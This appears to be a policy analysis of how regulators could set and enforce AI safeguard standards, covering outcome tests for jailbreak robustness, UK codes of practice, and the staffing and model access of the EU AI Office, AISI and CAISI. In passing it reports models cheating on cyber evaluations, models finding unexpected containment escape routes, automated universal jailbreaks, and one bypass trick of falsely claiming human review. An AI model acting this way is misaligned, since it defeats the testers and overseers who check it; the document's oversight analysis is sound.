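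- **Tests for dangerous capabilities** should stay abstract. Getting a model to show its full ability was "more art than science", and each developer knew best how to do it with its own models.
- **Protection against misuse** should also stay abstract, because the best techniques were changing.

On misuse, though, the paper suggested that standards bodies could set objectives, such as a level of robustness to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. Such an objective tests outcomes, so the paper argues against telling developers which technique to use. A regulator could follow its advice and still set a very demanding target.

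The paper gives an example of how a specific rule could become outdated. The rule would require developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had used that method, but by the time the paper was written, new research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better.

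Overall, they recommended that legislators begin with principles, have regulators and independent outsiders closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

New York's law superficially resembles this advice, since it sets exact rules for reporting but not for safeguards, but it leaves out the principle itself. The EU's Act comes much closer because it combines a general duty to mitigate risks with an office that can question how a developer meets that duty.

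### How well the argument holds up in 2026

Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind their recommendation and conceded that specific rules might be better if some of them were wrong. Two years later, several still look right. The risks remain poorly understood, as the July incidents showed, and the few companies at the frontier can still cope with some legal uncertainty.

Their assumption that safety practices were at an early stage is weaker than it was. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Its first edition, in August 2024, found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections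 under the developers' frameworks. A regulator writing a biological safeguard standard today could compare protections that several companies already use.

But companies can agree on what a policy should look like without agreeing on how strong the protections should be. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls its account of dangerous-capability testing a snapshot because the science is advancing so fast. An industry body has an interest in saying this, but AISI seems to hold a similar view. In October 2026 it published its opinion on which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need, along with how it would work with industry and others to *develop* them.

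The assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety measures is better supported for building safeguards than for breaking them. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) against the best-defended systems. In July, it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use. This work helps the case for outcome tests, which require a public body to be good at attacking safeguards, whereas prescribed measures would require it to be good at designing them.

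Everybody agrees that developers' interests differ from the public's, but it is unclear whether this favours principles or specific rules. Companies that nobody trusts to interpret a principle may also exploit a specific rule. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars performed well in emissions tests and much worse on the road. With AI, the model itself may also exploit a test, so a score can mislead a regulator even when the company has been honest. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

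The most important assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and there is still little evidence either way. The EU AI Office has been able to make such judgements since August but has not announced one. Judging practices and writing rules also seem less distinct than the paper suggests. An official who accepts one company's refusal training and rejects another's has applied a threshold, and after five or six decisions could probably write it down. Publishing it would show companies what to build and make it harder for an official to favour one of them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles can lead to arbitrary treatment. Washington has been accused of such treatment, namely restricting particular models on unspecified criteria.

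It is still easier for an official to judge a developer's argument before writing a standard, since the argument gives them something concrete to criticise. AISI and the companies have now done enough of this work on misuse for a regulator to attempt a provisional outcome test. Loss of control is much harder, because models keep finding escape routes that nobody expected, which makes it difficult to say what a fair trial of containment would include.

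Specific rules can also be a mistake. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that those regulators had started out knowing more than the industry. AI regulators, by contrast, begin with less knowledge than the companies they would regulate.

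### Choosing the number in an outcome test

Whoever writes an outcome test has to decide how many hours the safeguard must hold. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows what depends on that number.

Suppose a model's protection has a flaw that takes skilled testers 200 expert-hours to find on average, where an expert-hour is one skilled person working for one hour. Suppose also that they are equally likely to find it in every hour. The chance that a trial of *t* hours misses the flaw is then e^(−*t*/200):

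- A 100-hour trial misses it with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%.
- A 600-hour trial misses it with probability e^(−3), or about 5%.
- To bring the chance down to 1%, the trial would have to last about 920 hours.

So this weak safeguard would pass a 100-hour trial more often than not. A 600-hour trial would be much better at catching it, but would take four full-time testers nearly a month, and the developer would have to wait.

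Longer trials also fail some good safeguards. If a flaw in a competitor's safeguard takes 2,000 hours to find on average, testers would still find it within 600 hours about 26% of the time. Retesting, in turn, lets some weak safeguards pass. If a developer submitted a safeguard whose flaw takes 200 hours to find on average to ten separate 600-hour trials, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A regulator would therefore need to count failed attempts and ask what the developer had changed between them.

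To choose the number well, officials would need records of how long testers took to defeat earlier safeguards, including the trials in which testers gave up. Records of successes alone would make safeguards look weaker than they are. Officials would also need an estimate of how much time and skill a real attacker would bring, and they would need to know what the attacker gains from a jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces one useful answer is less serious than one that gets the model to help throughout the attacker's project.

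Even with a good number, passing would not prove that a system is safe. A trial can show only that particular people, using particular methods, found nothing in the time they had. Ten people working full-time for three months would put in about 5,200 hours, which would give them about a 93% chance of finding even the competitor's 2,000-hour flaw. The developer might notice them and close their accounts first, but a trial that tested only refusals would not measure that, so a good outcome test would have to include the monitoring too.

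The assumption that every hour is equally productive is also unrealistic. Testers try the obvious ideas first, so later hours may find less, and one clever idea can make the rest of the work trivial. Automated attacks weaken the measure further because they replace expert-hours with computing power. AISI has found that AI agents' measured capability changes when they are allowed more computing power. If testers use AI agents to look for flaws, a standard that specified hours but not computing power would leave out much of the attacker's effort.

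### Guidance without legal force

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have both published guidance that could help with this work. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The accompanying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for rigorous evaluation. The paper rests on a familiar idea in machine learning, that work goes faster when the problem is clearly stated and there is a good way to measure progress.

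In May 2025 the AI Security Institute added an example of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* applies the format to misuse safeguards. A safety case suits a regulator that enforces a principle, because the developer must state its reasoning in a form an official can challenge. It could also include the result of an outcome test as one piece of evidence.

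CAISI's predecessor wrote the American guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). This second public draft sets out voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and mitigating misuse risk throughout a model's life. According to NIST, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the second added an appendix on ways to evaluate models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) for a recommendation on risk thresholds too, which would have brought the guidance closer to defining an acceptable level of risk.

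No law appears to require developers to follow either body's guidance. California's SB 53 comes closest, since it requires large developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards. A developer could mention the NIST draft in its framework and explain why it had done something else.

### A code that shifts the burden of proof

British workplace law can give such guidance legal weight without making every detail compulsory. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* places general duties on employers, including duties to people they do not employ, and lets ministers add detailed regulations. Under section 16, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, can approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on meeting those duties and regulations.

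HSE may write a code itself or approve one that someone else has written, in whole or in part. It must first consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, plus any that the Secretary of State names, and obtain the Secretary of State's consent. HSE must also consult and obtain consent before revising a code or withdrawing its approval. A code that HSE drafts is close to a government-set standard, whereas approving an industry group's draft amounts to endorsement. HSE's ability to write its own code gives it a strong position if an industry draft is too weak.

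Under Section 17, departing from a code does not by itself make a company liable. But if prosecutors prove that the company departed from the code on a relevant point, the court must treat that point as proved against it, unless the company satisfies the court that it met the legal requirement in some other way.

Suppose Parliament enacted the general duty to prevent harm that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants, and a regulator approved a code that called for a 600-hour trial of biological safeguards. A developer that ran only 100 hours would not automatically have broken the law. But if the regulator prosecuted, the developer would have to show that it had met the duty in another way, perhaps by giving access only to laboratories whose staff it had checked. Developers could therefore use a better technique than the one in the code, but they would have trouble defending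 a shorter trial if their only reason was to save money.

This partly answers the worry about specific rules, because a code can be exact without banning alternatives. It also gives the code more weight than the EU's Code of Practice, since departing from the EU's code creates no automatic presumption against a provider. However, section 17 does not say that a company following the code has complied with the law. A British AI code on the same model would make departures risky, but it would not guarantee that companies following it were safe from prosecution.

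The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Britain has no equivalent general duty or regulator for AI to support a code. Officials writing a code on ladders or machine guards can learn from a long record of accidents in many workplaces. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and building a comparable record would mean letting biological attacks happen.

A bigger difference is that workplace hazards don't usually change in response to the safeguard. A guard that keeps hands out of a press this year will probably still do so next year, whereas people will search for ways around a model's refusals and share what they find.

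The right to use an equivalent method would also be less useful to an AI developer than to a factory. A factory that prefers its own ventilation system can show that it works by measuring the dust in the air. There is no accepted measure of how well a misuse safeguard works, so whoever has to prove equivalence will often lose, and a flexible code could become close to a binding rule. Prosecution happens only after an offence, so a regulator worried about a pandemic would also need the power to stop a release.

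### Can a written test keep up?

Opponents of government-set standards say that any exact requirement will soon be out of date, and AISI's own tests are good evidence for this. Its December 2025 trends report found that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber challenges, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. AISI reported that month that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, that the pace had quickened, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

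A rule that required extra protection only for models able to finish that simulation might have looked pointless in December and applied to the leading models by May. The rule would still have worked, because a test of *capability* decides which models need protection, and when every new model passes it, every new model gets the protection. Officials may need a harder test to trigger the next level of safeguards, since this one no longer distinguishes between models.

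A test of the *safeguard* becomes less protective as it ages, because weak protections keep passing after attackers have improved. AISI's automated jailbreak supports the objection better than its cyber results do. If a standard written in January 2026 had listed the attacks that testers must try, a developer could have passed in March without facing the most powerful one. An outcome test ages more slowly if it requires testers to use the best methods available at the time, but then a developer can't know in advance exactly what its safeguard will face.

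*Periodic review* is the obvious remedy, and the FRONTIER Act would have officials review their minimum requirements every year. That may be too slow to keep up with models' cyberattack abilities. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An ability limited to a few closely guarded models at one annual review could therefore be in models anyone can download well before the next.

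Events should therefore trigger reviews as well. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute listed the discovery of new ways around safeguards as one factor in deciding when to test a model. Such a discovery would also be a good reason to review the standard. A regulator would have to distinguish serious discoveries from the minor jailbreaks that appear constantly, or it would revise its rules too often.

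Even then, revising a document takes time. NIST first published its draft guidance on misuse risk in July 2024, and consultation on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. The two rounds of comment on this non-binding guidance therefore took nearly eight months. A binding rule would attract more objections and possibly a lawsuit.

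*Expiry dates* would force officials to revisit a standard, because it would lapse unless they renewed it. But developers who disliked the rule could benefit from delay. If a 600-hour trial expired in June and officials had not agreed on its replacement, no trial would be required in July. It would be safer to keep the old trial in force until a new one was ready, and to set a deadline for officials to publish their reasons for keeping or changing it. An outdated trial would usually be better than none, though this is less clear for a prescribed measure that hinders a better one.

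*Interim guidance* is faster. After a new attack became public, a regulator could tell developers within days that it expected them to defend against it, and revise the formal code later. This would work well under a general duty to keep risk acceptably low, because the regulator could treat a failure to respond as evidence that the developer had breached that duty. Under a law such as New York's, which has no such duty, a company could ignore the guidance without penalty.

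Section 15 of the 1974 Act also allows regulations to refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", so whoever updates the document also updates the legal requirement. For AI, a short regulation could require developers to pass the current version of AISI's biological safeguard trial, and AISI could improve the trial as often as needed. Parliament would be giving testers considerable power to change the law without a vote. That might be acceptable for the choice of attack methods, but less so for the number of hours, which determines how much risk the public bears and how long developers must wait.

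*Minimum standards that developers may exceed*, which ARI and the FRONTIER Act both propose, address the worry that a rule will hold back better safeguards. They help less when the minimum has become too low, because a company in a hurry to launch has little reason to do more than the law requires. A general duty above the minimum would let a regulator decide that a pass from last year was no longer enough, but developers would reasonably complain that this removed the certainty the test was supposed to provide. As a compromise, a pass could protect a developer from fines for past conduct, but not from an order to fix a weakness discovered later.

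## Do these bodies have the people and skills to write and check standards?

Any outcome test needs people to run it, update it when attackers improve, and act when a company fails it. Testing takes people such as hackers who can defeat a safeguard, biologists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds plausible, and engineers who can run the models. Writing rules takes fewer people, but they must understand both the law and how developers train models. Enforcement takes investigators and lawyers who can defend a decision in court against some of the richest companies in the world.

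A body can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. AISI has the largest testing team of the three but has never enforced anything. The European Commission has spent decades enforcing competition law against large companies but started hiring model testers only recently. CAISI tests models and writes guidance. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's draft guidelines on automated evaluations, and documents on the statistics of testing and on monitoring models after release. These cover how to measure a model, which is useful preparation for writing a standard, but they don't set how well a safeguard must work.

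### How many people each body has

The table mixes official figures with press reports and estimates, and the dates differ by more than a year.

| | EU AI Office | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (2026, before August) | About 250 (August 2025) | Under 80, perhaps about 40 (estimates, 2026) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (2026, before August) | More than 100 (mid-2026) | No known figure |
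| Budget | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | £66 million a year (mid-2026) | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan (fiscal 2026) |
| Computing resources | No known figure; test environments under construction (September 2026) | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing (mid-2026) | No known figure |
| Models tested | None announced (early December 2026) | No known total | More than 40 assessments (May 2026) |

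The total for Brussels is misleading because most of the AI Office does other work. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office's AI safety unit had just over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Counts from late July are slightly lower, at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Adding the regulation and compliance unit brings the total to 71, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

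The office is due to get more staff, though perhaps not soon. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions to open across the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case AP made them sound more imminent than they are. In late September, the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

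AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. The article does not explain how they chose that number. It compares 160 with the 36 people in place in August, which would mean more than quadrupling the safety unit. If the target covers both units, the 2027 posts would bring the total to about 111, more than two-thirds of the target. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the two units.

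CAISI's size is harder to establish. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has costed CAISI's work, puts CAISI's funding at $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. NIST's budget lists 93 AI posts, but these cover all the agency's AI work, including a separate laboratory's.

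In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If AISI still employed about 250 people, CAISI had fewer than about 80, and may have had far fewer. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for other expenses. However, some of CAISI's staff may be on another agency's payroll.

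The administration wants to expand CAISI. NIST requests $27 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, while *NIST Budget Update*, a June briefing by Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the planned total at $28 million. The request would create 34 posts, including five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Only one of the 34 job titles, "AI Standards Architect", mentions standards, and none of the posts is for a lawyer or an inspector. That makes sense for a body that publishes voluntary guidance, but CAISI would need quite different staff if Congress wanted it to enforce a binding rule.

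### What CAISI's 40 assessments show

CAISI announced in May that it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The assessments may vary enormously in depth, which could help explain how such a small office completed so many. NIST's March briefing lists automated tests of general skills such as mathematics, "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models, tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and national security tests on biology, chemistry and hacking. A thorough study of biological risk takes far more work than an automated mathematics test, but each could count as one assessment.

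Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it could measure the models' capabilities. Those tests did not measure how well the safeguards on the released versions work.

The published output is smaller. In its budget, NIST promises four published evaluation reports in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders may not be able to check even that output.

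There is some evidence about quality too. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This difference probably reflects AISI's greater resources, but it may understate CAISI's work, because CAISI's agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results. SecureWorld reports that CAISI had earlier found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, such as falsely telling the model that a human had reviewed a request, and that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

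CAISI's staff are well regarded, and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its leadership, however, has been unstable. The White House forced out one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that his successor resigned about three months later, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Their departure would leave a large gap in an office of perhaps 40 to 80 people. CNA also calls CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

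### Why London hired faster than Brussels

Pay is the most obvious problem for the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, with very little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with those in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave the Commission little room to offer more.

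The European Commission's hiring process makes recruitment even harder. It takes several months, and Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute and writes the newsletter on the AI Act, said candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most researchers from Britain, the United States, India and China. The Commission also tries to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth thought this was a political preference rather than a written rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI specialists was very small, and many of them preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

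The office has filled some important gaps since then. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. His colleague Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become the office's chief scientific adviser. But the office has grown slowly. It had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to reach about 160 by the end of the year, but months into 2026 Virkkunen put the figure at just over 140. In November 2025 the office was also planning to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*), so many of its new recruits may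 never work on frontier safeguards.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided several of these obstacles. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and pay more than the civil service normally does. It describes its design as "like a startup in the government", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it had been freed from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

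AISI can also offer researchers a job that is mostly research. Uuk suggested that its staff could focus entirely on advanced models because AISI wasn't part of a regulatory regime. A British regulator might find recruitment harder, since its staff would spend much of their time answering companies' lawyers and documenting decisions for a court.

### How much work a mandatory review would create

In spring and early summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable ready for release or already on the market. At that pace, the two companies alone would submit about a dozen models a year, so 20 a year from five companies seems a reasonable guess, though perhaps a low one.

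Each serious evaluation takes a lot of skilled labour. IFP points out that testers have to do more than run a benchmark. They have to experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its recorded reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was flawed.

Here is a rough calculation of what a 30-day review, like the one in the American AI Security Act, would require. Suppose the review covers five subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and the security of the model weights. Suppose each subject takes four people for the whole month, about what a 600-hour trial would need. Then:

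- One review occupies 20 people for a month.
- Twenty reviews a year take 400 person-months, or about 36 full-time staff if each works eleven months a year.
- If submissions arrive at random, at least three reviews would be under way on about 23% of days, which would take 60 people.

The peaks matter most because a company with a finished model won't want to wait for a team to become free. They would probably be higher than calculated, since companies time launches in response to each other. AISI could handle three reviews at once, but most of its technical staff would have to stop their research. The EU's safety unit could manage two only by putting everybody on them, including its managers, and CAISI would struggle with more than one or two. The act would give the job to the much larger NSA, but the number of its staff who could test a frontier model is not public.

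These bodies also need engineers to build the tests. IFP expects an evaluation to run for many years before it needs a major update, so CAISI could hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. That looks optimistic for cybersecurity, where models have already beaten one of AISI's attack simulations. Building and replacing tests is likely to be permanent work.

The calculation also helps to judge the call for 160 staff in Brussels. A body with 60 testers, 20 people to build tests, 20 to write and revise rules, and 40 to investigate companies and fight cases would need 140 people before support staff. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical staff, which would raise the total to between 154 and 163. The numbers for rules and enforcement are guesses, and automated testing could reduce the number of testers, but 160 people would not be excessive for a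 body that handled testing, rules and enforcement.

### What it would cost

IFP's estimate of CAISI's staffing and costs is the most detailed available. After talking to evaluation organisations, IFP estimated the staff needed for each task that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre, and compared the results with AISI. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million, of which nearly $25 million would go on developing evaluations and standards.

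Even the larger budget seems modest, since it is about what Britain already spends on AISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the British government's budget that goes to AISI. The larger budget also includes only about $6 million for computing, and it covers the Action Plan's tasks, which don't include enforcing binding rules. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of a House bill that would authorise $20 million a year, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need.

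*Higher pay* would be the simplest use of new money. NIST's budget assumes salaries of $143,913 to $169,279 for its new scientists. Paying 100 testers an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year. Most would still earn far less than they could at a leading company, but some would accept that for work they considered important, as AISI's recruits seem to have done. IFP says special federal hiring authorities could already allow CAISI to pay senior researchers above the normal ceiling. Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain wants the European Commission to offer competitive salaries and secure contracts. The Commission's new posts are contract positions, which may put off people with permanent jobs elsewhere.

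### Secondments and contractors

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. These recruits would bring current knowledge, which matters because last year's methods may already be obsolete. But someone on a two-year tour may be reluctant to fail a company that might hire them next. An engineer who was on loan from a developer, or still held its shares, would have an even clearer conflict of interest.

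Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to run CAISI. White House officials then removed him over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Giving up the equity had dealt with his most direct financial interest, so it is hard to see what more he could have done. A published rule on conflicts of interest would be fairer to recruits and make it harder to use a conflict as a pretext for removing them. It could require recruits to sell their shares, stay away from their former employer's models for two years, and wait six months before joining a company they had examined. Because there are only about five leading developers, each recusal would still take a tester off about a fifth of the work.

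CAISI can avoid much of this by borrowing people from other agencies, though IFP considers such loans too piecemeal to staff even a limited version of the centre. CAISI also uses outside organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, for benchmarks and data. Contractors can supply rare skills for a few weeks at a time. But a firm that also sells its services to developers has a reason not to upset them, and officials need enough expertise to notice when a contractor's work is poor. Officials should still decide whether a company has broken the law, because contractors are not accountable to the public.

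### Fees and pooling

Developers could pay for their own supervision. IFP's $84 million, divided equally among five companies, would come to about $17 million each, or about 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. In the United States and Europe, drug companies already pay towards the cost of reviewing their products, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge large online platforms for supervising them.

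If an agency earned a fee for each review, it might rush reviews or avoid annoying regular customers. Congress or the EU could largely avoid this by setting a levy in law that companies pay regardless of the results. Voluntary donations are much riskier because a company can stop paying after a bad result. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation through which industry and philanthropies could fund fellowships and partnerships at CAISI. That could work for general training, but a developer should not be able to choose which of its examiners to sponsor.

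These bodies can also get help from other agencies and from each other. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS that brings in specialists from the Department of Energy, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and other parts of the federal government. This gives CAISI, a small office, access to people who understand nuclear weapons or classified intelligence. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos.

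It makes little sense for three governments to spend 600 hours each trying to bypass the same refusals. A joint trial could free staff in two of them for other subjects. But to fine a company, a regulator would need evidence it could produce in court, and AISI might not be able to hand over classified methods or information given to it in confidence. Governments can also block each other's access to models, as the US government temporarily did to AISI with American models this year. Sharing work therefore suits developing tests better than enforcement, where each regulator needs some capacity of its own.

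### Does weak capacity argue for leaving standards to developers?

An opponent of government-set standards could argue from these figures that forty officials in Brussels, or a similar number in Washington, know less about frontier models than the companies do and so will write bad rules. IFP wants a stronger CAISI, but it agrees that companies keep much of what they know secret and that government rarely gets more than high-level briefings.

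Supporters reply that governments hire experts once an agency has a mandate. The record only partly supports this. The Commission has had a mandate since 2024, and two years later its safety unit had about 40 people, though it advertised new posts as its enforcement powers took effect. AISI has far more technical staff but no regulatory mandate. Britain recruited them through early political support, a large budget and freedom from normal hiring rules. If a law gives an agency duties without these advantages, the agency may be largely unable to carry out those duties.

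Even if developers write the standards, government still needs skilled officials unless it gives up on checking them. When ten companies each write their own risk tiers, as the EU's Code allows, officials must understand ten different arguments, each by people who know the model better than they do. One published test of refusals would take more work to write, but officials could use it on every model and compare the results. A small office therefore has a good reason to prefer a common standard, at least for safeguards that are already testable.

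Weak capacity is a much better argument against doing everything at once than against writing standards at all. An office with 40 people should not write detailed rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks, containment, weight security and manipulation in its first year. It could start with protection against biological misuse, where AISI and the companies have done the most work, and delay any mandatory review until it has enough testers. Otherwise, if the law allows a model to be released when its review isn't finished in time, the most dangerous model could get through because it arrived in a busy month.

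## Does dependence on voluntary access compromise the testers' independence?

More staff would do little good if developers stopped sending AISI and CAISI their models. Both institutes can test unreleased models only with the developers' consent, so they might go easy on a developer to stay on good terms with it. There is little public evidence that either has done so. But AISI lost access to some new American models in autumn 2026, and the pressure to withhold them seems to have come more from the White House than from the developers.

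### What the agreements cover, and what is secret

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, under the Biden administration. CAISI has since renegotiated these to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, so the terms of testing depend on who is in government as well as on the companies.

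Developers may give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes. Nothing made public so far requires a developer to also supply the version that customers will use.

The Indian Express reports that AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. In a written answer to Parliament in March, recorded in Hansard, Kanishka Narayan said that AISI also recommends ways to reduce risks and that its tests had found many vulnerabilities.

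Neither institute appears to have published its agreements in full. Outsiders therefore don't know:

- how long before release a developer must hand over a model;
- whether the testers get the final version;
- whether the developer can delay a report or remove parts of it;
- how either side can end the arrangement.

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, which usually aren't legally binding, so either company could probably withdraw without a penalty.

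According to Semafor, the White House also decided not to publish its framework for the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order, though officials briefed selected companies on how the reviews would work. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

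Some of this secrecy is justified. If AISI published its questions about pathogens, developers could train their models to pass and attackers would learn what to ask. But AISI and CAISI could disclose notice periods and rules on publication without helping anyone build a weapon.

A parliamentary committee could ask about the confidential terms in private, but MPs have had trouble getting a meeting. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He complained that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a request made almost two months earlier, and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

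### Choosing the model and the timetable

A developer that picks which models to send can withhold a worrying one, or send an early version and change it before release. De Zoete told MPs in September that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reports. That is not every model, but an institute of AISI's size would have to leave some out anyway, and it makes sense to concentrate on the models that can do something new.

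Companies have also sent AISI models that were likely to produce alarming results. Anthropic considered Mythos, which it announced in April, too good at finding security flaws for general release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Companies that wanted only flattering results would probably have withheld these models from AISI.

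Time is harder to judge. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. But the release date doesn't show how long AISI had been working on the model before the announcement.

A company could weaken a test by delivering the model late, without hiding anything or asking for a favour. Honest companies deliver late too. Four testers who receive a model a week before launch can put in about 160 hours. They would miss the hypothetical 200-hour flaw about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% in a 600-hour trial.

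No public evidence shows that a developer has delivered a weak model late to limit testing, but there is also no public record of how much time AISI or CAISI usually gets. The institutes could largely fill this gap themselves by stating in every report which version they tested and for how many hours. Readers could then tell whether a model withstood a long attack or was barely examined.

### Influence over publication

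A developer has good reasons to read a report before it is published. The testers may have misunderstood something, or may be about to publish a working attack that the company hasn't yet blocked. But early access to the report also lets the company argue for softer wording.

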